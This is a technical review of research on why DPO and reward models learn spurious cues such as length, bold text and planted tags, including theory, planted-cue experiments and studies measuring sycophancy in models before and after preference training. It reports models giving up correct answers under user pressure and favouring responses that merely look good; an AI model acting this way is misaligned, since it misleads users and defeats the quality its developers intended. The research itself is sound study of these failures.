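A cue can predict the label in most pairs and still have no lasting effect on the trained model. Suppose longer answers win 60 per cent of the time, but only because they are more often correct. A policy that already favours correct answers gains nothing by also favouring long ones. In a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moya and colleagues studied when DPO gives a cue weight of its own.

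They prove that a cue almost always gains weight if it is more common in chosen responses or correlates with quality. The proof is sound, but it has an important exception. If the labels depend only on core features and the policy can represent that dependence, DPO trained to convergence ignores the cue. Whether a cue gains weight in practice therefore depends on which of these conditions fails.

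### Core features, spurious features and the policy

The theory represents every response by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(*x*, *y*), which has two parts. The core features $\phi_c$, which the paper calls causal, determine how good the response is. The spurious features $\phi_s$ correlate with the labels in the training data, but that correlation may not last. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so only the difference between their features matters:

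$$\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l) = [\Delta\phi_c;\ \Delta\phi_s]$$

The entry for lists is 1 if only the chosen response has a bulleted list, and −1 if only the rejected one does.

The invariance assumption formally defines "spurious" features as those that can change without changing people's preferences, as long as the response's core features stay the same. When utility is a weighted sum of features, every spurious feature therefore has a true weight of zero.

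The assumption is hard to reconcile with the paper's decision to count length as spurious even when annotators reward it. One way to reconcile them is to read the assumption as describing what people want from the model in use, rather than the labels annotators give. The mathematics differs between the two readings.

The policy is log-linear, which means that the log of a response's probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant for each prompt:

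$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

Training can change only the weights θ. Training a real language model also changes how it represents features, so the theory is at best an approximation there. If the reference model has the same form, the normalising terms cancel between the two responses, and the margin and the loss become

$$m = \beta\,\tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi\big), \qquad \tilde\theta = \theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

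DPO is now a logistic regression on the feature differences, and its coefficients $\tilde\theta$ are the changes that training makes to the feature weights. If the cue's coefficient is zero, the cue keeps the weight it had in the reference model, which may not be zero. A linear reward model has the same loss with β = 1 and reference weights of zero, so the results also apply to the first stage of RLHF.

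### From the first step to the equilibrium

Before training, the policy equals the reference model and every pair has a gradient weight of one half. Averaged over the data, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi] = [\mu_c;\ \mu_s]$$

Here $\mu$ is the average amount by which chosen responses exceed rejected ones on each feature. If $\mu_s$ is not zero, the first update gives the cue some weight. For a feature that a response either has or lacks, $\mu_s$ is the gap $p_c - p_r$ that determines the single-feature accuracy. That accuracy is therefore a good guide to how much weight DPO gives a cue at the start.

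Later updates can undo this early movement. As margins grow, pairs that the policy already ranks correctly lose weight. To find where training comes to rest, Moya and colleagues replace the curved gradient weight by a straight line, $1-\sigma(m) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. The error is below 0.02 for margins between −1 and 1, and below 0.12 between −2 and 2. The average gradient becomes

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde\theta, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

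The matrix Σ holds the second moments, the average products of pairs of feature differences. Its off-diagonal entry $\Sigma_{sc}$ is positive when the response with better core features also tends to have more of the cue. Setting the gradient to zero gives the linearised equilibrium:

$$\tilde\theta^{\star} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

With one core feature and one cue, the cue's weight works out as

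$$\tilde\theta_s^{\star} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the paper's two channels. Mean bias, the term with $\mu_s$, arises when a cue is more common in winners than in losers. Correlation leakage, the term with $\Sigma_{sc}$, arises when a cue varies with a core feature. If either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, the cue's weight is "generically" nonzero, provided that Σ is positive definite, meaning no feature is an exact combination of the others.

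### An example with two features

Take β = 1, second moments of 1 for both features, a cross-moment of 0.5 and a core mean of 0.4. Only the cue's mean varies:

| Cue mean | Mean-bias term | Leakage term | Cue weight | Core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | −0.53 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.53 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.80 |

DPO gives the cue a positive weight when the cue mean is 0.3. When the mean is 0, it gives the cue a negative weight, even though the cue is no more common in winners than in losers. Better responses tend to have the cue, so winners would have it more often unless something in the labels offset that tendency. The negative weight captures this offset.

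When the mean is 0.2, the two terms cancel and DPO gives the cue no weight. If exactly one response in each pair has the cue, that mean corresponds to a single-feature accuracy of 60 per cent, so an audit would flag the cue even though DPO doesn't use it.

### Why the cancellation is not a coincidence

A footnote to the proof addresses this case by defining "generically" as outside a set of measure zero, so means and second moments picked at random would have no chance of producing an exact cancellation. But in a real dataset, both depend on how people chose the winners, so they do not vary independently.

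Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a weight *v* on each feature. For two responses A and B with feature difference *d* (A minus B), A wins with probability $\sigma(v^\top d)$. When preferences are weak, this is roughly $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 v^\top d$. The winner-minus-loser difference is *d* if A wins and −*d* if B wins, so its average for this pair is about $\tfrac12 (v^\top d)\,d$. Averaging over all pairs gives

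$$\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,v \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde\theta^{\star} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu \approx \frac{v}{\beta}$$

DPO recovers the annotators' own weights, divided by β. If annotators ignore the cue, $v_s = 0$ and DPO gives the cue no weight, however strongly it correlates with quality. In the example, annotators with a weight of 0.8 on the core feature and 0 on the cue produce means of exactly 0.4 and 0.2, which is the row where the two terms cancel. The other two rows would result if annotators gave the cue a weight of 0.27 or −0.53.

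This result holds without the straight-line approximation. The expected loss on a pair is lowest when σ(*m*) equals the true probability that the chosen response wins. A policy with $\tilde\theta = v/\beta$ achieves this on every pair, so no other policy has a lower average loss. When Σ is positive definite, the loss has only one minimum, and the cue has zero weight there. Statisticians call this the consistency of a correctly specified logistic regression.

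So on a strict reading of the invariance assumption, with Bradley-Terry labels that depend only on core features, every dataset lies in the set of measure zero. Moya and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model and uses only the statistics of feature differences. But this leaves open which statistics the labelling process produces, so the theorem cannot show whether a cue will gain weight.

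*Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), has the same gap. It assumes that preferences depend only on core features, but then says that both channels make the policy rely on the cue. With Bradley-Terry labels and a log-linear policy, the channels would cancel.

### What has to go wrong

In the simplest case, a cue gains weight because annotators reward it, and DPO trains the policy to share their preference. Sharma and colleagues' regression on human votes in effect estimates *v*, and agreement with the user had a positive weight even with truthfulness and 21 other features in the model. This suggests that annotators did reward agreement, although a quality missing from the 23 features could produce the same coefficient.

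A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a July 2026 forum post about the ICML paper, describes an extreme case in which annotators label responses by how good they look on a quick read, and looking good has a correlation of, say, 0.8 with real quality. The policy then puts nearly all its weight on looking good, because nothing else predicts the labels as well.

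DPO can also give weight to a spurious cue when the annotators are not at fault. If the policy represents the core features poorly, a correlated cue can receive weight in their place. For the labels in the last row of the table, where the cue deserves no weight, removing the core feature from the policy raises the cue's weight from 0 to 0.4. If the policy instead has a noisy version of the core feature, with noise of variance 1 (equal to the feature's own second moment), the same labels give linearised weights of 0.34 for the core feature and 0.23 for the cue. This failure may be common, because a language model can represent length more easily than the correctness of a hard proof, but the theory cannot measure how common.

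One of the paper's examples, on reward learning, has five items, and the cue is present in exactly the ones that have a particular core feature, so no number of comparisons can separate the two. Training from zero would split the core feature's true weight of 0.1 evenly between them, and the 0.05 on the cue would never go away. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because Σ is not positive definite.

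A cue can also predict the label for reasons unrelated to quality. Under the model-size rule, for example, the label records which model wrote the response, so DPO gives weight to any stylistic habit that identifies the model, even if no annotator likes it.

Finally, training may stop before it reaches the equilibrium. The first update in the last row of the table still gives the cue half as much weight as the core feature, because the means are 0.2 and 0.4. With small steps, the cue's weight then follows

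$$\tilde\theta_s(\tau) = 0.4\,\big(e^{-\tau/2} - e^{-3\tau/2}\big)$$

where τ is the number of steps times the learning rate times β²/4. It peaks at 0.15 when τ is about 1.1, at which point the core weight is 0.49, and then slowly falls back to zero. A developer who stopped at the peak would ship a policy that likes the cue, although the annotators were indifferent to it. The stronger the correlation, the longer the decline takes. Any other limit on how far the weights can move, such as a penalty on their size, has a similar effect.

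### Labels that are never wrong

The forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* makes a stronger claim than the paper. It assumes a linear utility function, infinite data and no perfect correlation between spurious and core features. It also assumes that the label never favours the worse response and that training doesn't change the weights much. Even then, the researchers write, DPO puts nonzero weight on spurious features. In the comments, they say they expect DPO to give some weight to whether a response merely looks good, even if the labels match true quality perfectly.

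In the Bradley-Terry model the worse response sometimes wins, so labels that are never wrong don't fit it. The policy cannot represent such labels either, because σ(*m*) reaches 1 only for an infinite margin. The cancellation argument therefore does not apply, and the researchers can be right.

A small example shows how. Suppose every winner is better than its loser by either 0.5 or 1.5 on a single core feature, half the time each. Whatever the size of the difference, the cue appears only in the winner in three quarters of the pairs and only in the loser in the rest. Then

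$$\mu = \begin{bmatrix}1\\0.5\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{bmatrix}1.25 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tilde\theta^{\star} = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu = \begin{bmatrix}1.5\\0.25\end{bmatrix}$$

DPO gives the cue a weight of 0.25 even though every label is correct. The cue helps because the modest weight on the core feature leaves small margins on the close pairs, and the cue widens most of them.

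If training continues, the core weight in this example grows without limit, while the cue's weight approaches ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. The cue therefore keeps its weight, which supports the researchers' literal claim, but its share of the margin shrinks towards zero, and so does its power to change which response the policy prefers. By then the margins are far too large for the linearised theory to apply.

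The result also depends on how the features are distributed. If they are jointly normal, the linear formula gives the cue zero weight even when every label is correct. The post is right that a model can rely on a spurious cue despite correct labels, but this does not always happen.

### What the linear experiments tested

The paper's appendix describes three sets of simulations that together nearly test the cancellation. Each used five core and five spurious features, 10,000 pairs, β = 0.5 and 15,000 steps of gradient descent, and was repeated with 30 random seeds.

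| How the researchers made the pairs | What happened to the cue's weight |
|---|---|
| No annotator: they drew feature differences directly, with a nonzero mean | Rose towards the value the linear formula predicts |
| Annotator who uses only core features, with cues correlated to them | Overshot, then drifted down, and ended above the prediction |
| Annotator who rewards core features and cues, with all features independent | Ended above the linear prediction, but matched a corrected one |

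In the first set, the researchers could choose any means and second moments, which is the situation that "generically" describes. In the third, the annotator rewards the cue, so the cue should gain weight. The correction there accounts for margins too large for the linear formula. It multiplies all the weights by the same number, so it cannot make a zero weight positive.

Only the second set satisfies the strict reading of the invariance assumption, and on that set the cue's weight rises and then declines, as the cancellation argument predicts. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap that remained at the end to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. Slow convergence could also explain it. With their learning rate and β, the cue weight in the two-feature example would peak after about 3,500 steps and still be a quarter of its peak value after 15,000.

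The labels in the main linear dataset are described as depending on the full feature difference, including the cues. A positive cue weight there confirms that DPO learns what annotators reward, but it isn't evidence that DPO adds a bias of its own.

### Shift error and estimation error

A cue with some weight does no harm as long as it keeps predicting quality. Moya and colleagues write *P* for the distribution of pairs in training and *Q* for the distribution the model meets in use, and measure performance by *J*, the average log-likelihood of the correct preference (the loss with its sign reversed). If the core features keep the same averages, then to first order

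$$J_Q(\theta) - J_P(\theta) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s^\top\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big)$$

When the cue's average changes, the average margin changes by the cue's weight times that change. In the first row of the two-feature example, the average margin in training is 0.35, with 0.27 from the core feature and 0.08 from the cue. If the cue reverses, so that its average goes from 0.3 to −0.3, the average margin falls to 0.19.

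If the cue stops predicting anything, the average margin falls only to 0.27, but the cue still adds noise to it, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across pairs, as large as the core feature's average contribution. *Selective Tie Learning* measures spurious reliance by the mean square of the cue's contribution to the margin, before multiplying by β, and calls this spurious energy. Spurious energy is 0.07 in the first row of the table and 0.28 in the second, where the policy avoids the cue.

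A policy trained on a finite dataset also has ordinary sampling error. To keep the two problems apart, Moya and colleagues compare three sets of weights: the estimate $\hat\theta$ from *n* training pairs, the optimum $\theta_{\mathrm{train}}$ that infinite training data would give, and the optimum $\theta_Q^{\star}$ for the conditions of use. The total shortfall splits into

$$J_Q(\theta_Q^{\star}) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q^{\star}) - J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}})}_{\text{shift term}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\mathrm{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation term}}$$

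The sample size appears only in the estimation term. To bound it, the researchers assume bounded features and weights, small margins, and conditions of use that are not too different from training. The bound then depends on

$$\Gamma_n = B\sqrt{\lambda} + \beta\,\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\Big(d + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)}$$

where *d* is the number of features, δ the allowed chance that the bound fails, *B* the limit on the size of the weights and λ the strength of a small penalty on them. With the settings of their linear deployment runs (*d* = 10, β = 1, δ = 0.05, *B* = 1, λ = 0.0001), Γ falls from about 0.73 for 200 pairs to 0.06 for 50,000. The shift term stays the same however many pairs the developer collects from the same source.

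However, a policy can have a positive shift term without relying on a cue. The optimum for the conditions of use may itself exploit a cue that happens to work there. A policy that ignores cues would then fall short of that optimum and have a positive shift term, even though it does what its developers wanted. The term measures spurious reliance best when the optimum for the conditions of use gives the cue no weight.

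### More data from the same source

The linear deployment runs used between 200 and 50,000 training pairs, and the researchers reversed the cues for testing. With more data, accuracy on familiar pairs rose slightly, but accuracy with reversed cues levelled off just below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

This result is puzzling because the listed label model uses only core features, so a fully trained policy should have ignored the cue. The limit on the size of the weights may partly explain it, since a policy that cannot give the core features their full weight will use a correlated cue to widen its margins. But if all features have the same scale, accuracy should still be above one half, so something else in the set-up probably contributes too.

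The neural network experiment is easier to interpret. Each response had a hidden quality score, and the Bradley-Terry labels depended only on that score. A fixed random network mixed ten core features, ten spurious features and one strong shortcut, so that the network being trained received none of them directly. That network scored each response and was trained with the same pairwise loss.

The cues were positively correlated with quality in training but negatively correlated with it in the adversarial test. Accuracy on that test was about 25 per cent whether the network was trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000, meaning that it ranked the worse response higher about three times out of four.

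The settings suggest why. Each core feature was a copy of quality with a noise level of 1.0, while the shortcut had a noise level of 0.15 and a coefficient of 6 on quality. If the shortcut was six times quality plus that noise, it alone gave quality to within about 0.025, while an average of all ten core features gave it only to within about 0.32. A good predictor of these labels would therefore rely on the shortcut. This is the case of badly represented core features, and training on more pairs only brings the network closer to that predictor.

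The plateau is good evidence that more of the same data will not remove a cue that the data favour. It doesn't show that a cue would gain weight from correlation alone, with noise-free core features and labels that depend only on them. In their summary for general readers, Moya and colleagues conclude that more data does not help unless the structure of the supervision changes. Their remedy, adding ties to the training pairs, is based on this idea. Less noise in the core features should also help, but the paper reports no run that varied that noise.

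## What controlled experiments show about models trained on planted cues

Researchers choose which features are spurious in a simulation, but in natural preference data cues are confounded with quality. Curci and colleagues could therefore only infer that style had hindered the models they trained on single generator pairs.

Planting a cue avoids this problem. Researchers add a feature they know is irrelevant, vary how often it appears with the right answer, and train a model on the resulting data. They then test the model on examples where the cue is missing or appears with a wrong answer. If changing only the cue changes the model's answers, the model was relying on it.

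### Removing a cue is a weaker test than reversing it

Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, put the cue in the prompt. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with the tag "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. The training answers were always correct. When the researchers removed the tags, the models still got 72 to 78 per cent of questions right on average. When they moved the high tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 per cent of the time. A nonsense word in place of "Reward" had the same effect. Testing the models only without tags would not have revealed that they had learned to follow the tags.

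*Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of image-quality ratings, shows the same thing for reinforcement learning. Models trained with a cue that predicted the rating did worse than a control group when the cue was reversed. For two of the cues, an arbitrary letter and an irrelevant sentence, removing the cue brought the models back to the control group's level.

Models follow a planted cue far more often when it was reliable in training. On school science questions, Jia and Wu's model followed a misleading tag 94.6 per cent of the time if the tag had always been right in training, and 5.3 per cent of the time if it had been right half the time. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that learned by reinforcement when to use a search tool. The agents learned the shortcut when the cue was paired with the search tool in at least 80 per cent of the examples containing the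 cue, and mostly ignored the cue at 70 per cent or below.

Jia and Wu also tried DPO on one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with the correct letter as the chosen response and a random wrong letter as the rejected one. When the tag was misplaced, the model scored the wrong letter highest on 80.9 per cent of questions with β = 0.05 and on 61.9 per cent with β = 0.1, compared with 99.0 per cent for supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. Without tags, the same wrong letters scored highest on 6 to 14 per cent of questions. At β = 0.5 the model scored option A highest on every question, so that run gives no information about the cue.

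The comparison between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is rough, because the learning rates differed and the researchers measured the score of the first letter instead of a finished answer. In every training pair, the correct letter was also the tagged letter, so nothing in the data separated correctness from the tag. DPO offers no protection against learning the tag in that situation, but in this test it did no worse than supervised fine-tuning.

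### Three training methods on the same flawed data

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) report the broadest comparison of methods in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than pairs. They used nine flawed datasets, each in a mild and a severe version, which gave 162 trained models.

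The datasets covered school maths problems, questions about a passage of text, and writing under constraints such as a maximum sentence length. The researchers planted two kinds of artefact. In "feature ambiguity", correct responses contain an irrelevant pattern, such as a date, that incorrect ones lack. In "distributional narrowness", the training data cover only a small part of the task. For example, every correct answer to a maths problem lies between 1 and 5, or the chosen response to every question about a passage is "no answer".

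The artefact affected 10 per cent of the examples in the mild version and 90 per cent in the severe one. If the cue appears only in chosen responses and the remaining pairs are neutral, its single-feature accuracy is 55 per cent in the mild version and 95 per cent in the severe one. The researchers then tested the models on a wider range of questions than the training data covered. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models, in per cent, after mild and severe contamination.

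| Task and artefact | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: answers from 1 to 5 only | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passages: certain common words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passages: a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passages: answer never near the start | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
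| Passages: "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Constraints: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Constraints: short sentences, fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Constraints: banned word, fixed last word | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

DPO and KTO did much better than supervised fine-tuning in maths, but supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about passages. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that imitating whole answers helps a model attend to the passage, whereas preference methods may overemphasise surface patterns. However, both gaps already existed with mild contamination, and severe contamination lowered DPO's scores on passage questions by at most 2.5 points. Supervised fine-tuning lost 11.9 points on one passage dataset and 35.7 on another, while its maths scores improved as contamination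 increased.

Scores collapsed on the "no answer" data because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy the chosen responses, and nine in ten of those were "no answer". A larger model did not prevent this, as the 70-billion-parameter model fell furthest, from 47.2 to 7.0 per cent.

DPO's average accuracy varied by no more than 3 points across the nine datasets. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that DPO is especially prone to shortcuts, because DPO may have changed the models less than supervised fine-tuning did. The researchers ran supervised fine-tuning for three passes through the data and DPO for one, with a learning rate nearly seven times lower. They report no results for the original models or for models trained on clean data. After mild contamination, the DPO models scored between 30.5 and 31.1 per cent on passages regardless of the training dataset, as one would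 expect if training had barely altered them.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of spurious reliance, because a model could add a needless date to every answer and still be right. The study is good evidence against the claim that DPO is generally the most fragile method, but it can't show that DPO resists cues when training is strong enough to change the model's behaviour.

### A few hundred pairs can create a taste for bold text

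In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues directly measured a reward model's preference for formatting. They took UltraFeedback, deleted every example that contained the format under study, and added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had bold text or a list and the rejected one was the same response without it. They trained a reward model on this mixture and tested it on 200 pairs that differed only in the format. An unbiased reward model would prefer the formatted version half the time.

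| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7 per cent was no more than about 500.

The linear theory helps explain why so few are enough. Suppose the cue separates the two responses in a share *q* of pairs, and the response with the cue wins a fraction *r* of the time. Planted pairs differ in nothing else, so there is no correlation with core features. The cue's mean is then *q*(2*r* − 1), its second moment is *q*, and the equilibrium weight is

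$$\tilde\theta_s^{\star} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{q(2r-1)}{q} = \frac{2}{\beta}(2r-1)$$

The share *q* cancels, so a rare cue ends up with the same weight as a common one if it is equally reliable, although it takes longer to get there. The other pairs don't reduce this weight, because the cue is absent from them or equally present on both sides. The mild datasets in Shuieh and colleagues' study may therefore still be harmful. Few of their pairs contained the cue, but it always marked the right answer in those that did.

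Zhang and colleagues next used their reward models to label data for DPO. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, wrote five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest became the pair. The chat model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO made it use more. The increase was larger when the reward model's training data included the planted pairs, but it occurred even when that data contained neither format.

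The effect also grew when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to label. The researchers started from a much less biased model and split 60,000 prompts into three rounds. After the first round of 20,000, the model was about as biased as one trained with ordinary DPO on all 60,000, and later rounds made it more biased. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more bias than ordinary DPO.

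These experiments planted cues in the reward model's data, whereas the goblin experiment by Bhalla and colleagues tested DPO directly by planting the cue in the DPO data. Zhang and colleagues only tested existing judges on emojis and did not plant them, despite their paper's title. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis in 86.75 per cent of pairs, while the implicit reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, was higher for that version in 26.5 per cent.

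Later work confirmed that the preference for formatting is widespread and looked for ways to remove it. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from a French public chatbot arena. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19.0 per cent higher odds of winning, or a 54 per cent chance in an otherwise even contest. *SteerRM* (2026) found that different reward models represent formatting in similar ways in their early layers, so developers can reuse one set of internal features to correct several models.

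Zhang and colleagues had already tried a simpler correction that penalised any correlation between the reward and the amount of bold text. It cut a reward model's preference for bold from 89.0 to 54.5 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57 per cent of the data and made the reward model worse. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the penalty to relationships that a simple correlation misses, and reports less bias and better results after reinforcement learning.

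### What planting leaves out

Natural cues occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate than the effect of a planted cue. In the French votes, the advantage of bold text was 27.0 per cent when the researchers analysed it alone and 19.0 per cent after they adjusted for four other formatting features. For lists, it dropped from 16.8 to 6.6 per cent. Natural cues can also be partly legitimate, since a list sometimes makes an answer clearer.

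Planting a cue can prove that a training method is able to pick it up, but it can't show how much of a released model's behaviour comes from cues in its natural training data. It can't reveal a cue that nobody thought to plant, either. Researchers who study sycophancy have therefore also compared models before and after each stage of a real training process.

### Sycophancy before and after DPO

Isolating the effect of DPO requires comparing a checkpoint from just before the DPO stage with one from just after it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B (Base, Instruct and Think) against a simulated user who defended a mistaken view for up to 25 turns. Base is the pretrained model and the other two are separate finished models, so their differences from Base reflect all of post-training, not only DPO. On questions that assumed a stereotype, Instruct gave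 in 44 per cent of the time and Base 8 per cent, but Base often repeated itself without engaging with the argument.

Two other studies have the right checkpoints. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model admit its mistake, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three existing tests. One applies increasingly strong rebuttals to correct answers about maths and medicine, another measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and the third looks for excessive support in personal advice. The first row of the table shows Blank and colleagues' result, and the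 other rows show Yang and colleagues' results.

| Model | Test | Sycophancy before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Short challenges | 12% | 32% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Strong rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Stated opinions | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Personal advice | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Strong rebuttals | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Stated opinions | 84.8% | 92.0% |
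| Tülu 3 8B | Personal advice | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the models had at least 92 per cent of their later sycophancy score before it began. They found increases in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, three of the nine involve SmolLM3, whose developers used a variant of DPO, and none of those showed an increase, so sycophancy rose in four of the six comparisons that used standard DPO. Other companies' chatbots also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, which may have carried over sycophancy from those chatbots' own preference training.

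The tests also measure different behaviours, which helps explain why studies disagree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Even the pretrained models shifted towards a claim that appeared in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But the pretrained models that could be tested in conversation mostly kept their answer when the user merely objected, while every model with further training gave way more often. In Olmo 2, giving way became more common after supervised fine-tuning, again after DPO, and again in the final model. In Tülu 3, it was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it.

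Yao and colleagues also point out that counting changed answers can misrepresent how much a user's claim influences a model. A model changes its answer only if the claim outweighs its initial confidence. If the claim shifts the log-odds by 2, a model that favours its own answer by 1 will switch, but one that favours it by 3 will not. Post-training increased this margin by a factor of 2 to 20 in the typical case, so a model can appear more resistant even though the claim shifts its log-odds just as much.

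Blank and colleagues then changed the DPO data, which gives the clearest evidence of cause. About half of Olmo 3's pairs follow the model-size rule, and the larger of the two Qwen3 models that wrote them is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone raised the sycophancy rate from 12 per cent to 35 per cent, while training with the winners and losers swapped lowered it to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 pairs of generators, the log ratio of the two generators' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained model's rate.

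The same thing happened with Tülu 3. Its official DPO data combine responses from many models with a judge's preferences, and training on them slightly lowered sycophancy on Blank and colleagues' test. When the researchers replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy. DPO can therefore raise or lower sycophancy, depending on which models wrote the responses.

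The size of the increase also depended on the loss. Supervised fine-tuning on Olmo 3's chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other losses that contrast good and bad responses produced at least as much as DPO. This qualifies the result from Shuieh and colleagues, whose DPO runs barely responded to planted artefacts, because here DPO picked up an unwanted trait more strongly than supervised fine-tuning did.

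Searching the pairs for agreement would not have revealed this trait. Only 4 per cent of them had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving up a correct answer under pressure. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that response was the chosen one only 10.6 per cent of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs ranked as most suspicious by an automatic method made no difference. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, unlike a planted tag or a block of bold text.

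Average rates can also hide how DPO changes which questions a model gives in on when a user disagrees. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints. They wrote a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had a user disagree. Most lineages gave in readily before post-training, which typically changed the average rate by about 11 percentage points, up or down. The pretrained model's behaviour predicted little about which questions the finished model gave in on, the fine-tuned checkpoint's predicted part of it, and the DPO checkpoint's predicted most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85 per cent of the error that remained after accounting for behaviour without pressure, compared with 19 per cent for a different model trained from the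 same base.

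## Other failures called overfitting: unbounded margins, falling likelihoods and over-optimisation

A model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data from the same source. The usual test for overfitting, which compares the two, does not detect reliance on a spurious cue such as length. If longer responses win most of the training pairs, they win most of the held-out pairs too, so a policy that favours length does well on both.

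Researchers also use "overfitting" for three other faults of DPO: margins that grow without limit, chosen responses that become less likely, and policies that get worse as training continues. Each can occur even when the data contains no spurious cues, and fixing it usually doesn't remove any cues that are there.

### Margins that never stop growing

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal margin *m* is the log-odds, log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. DPO would converge to this margin if the pair appeared in the data many times, with B winning one time in five. But preference datasets usually record only one verdict per pair, so a single win for A has the same effect as a unanimous vote, and the loss −log σ(*m*) keeps falling however large the margin becomes. Adding annotators helps only slowly, since five independent annotators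 would still all agree on about a third of such pairs.

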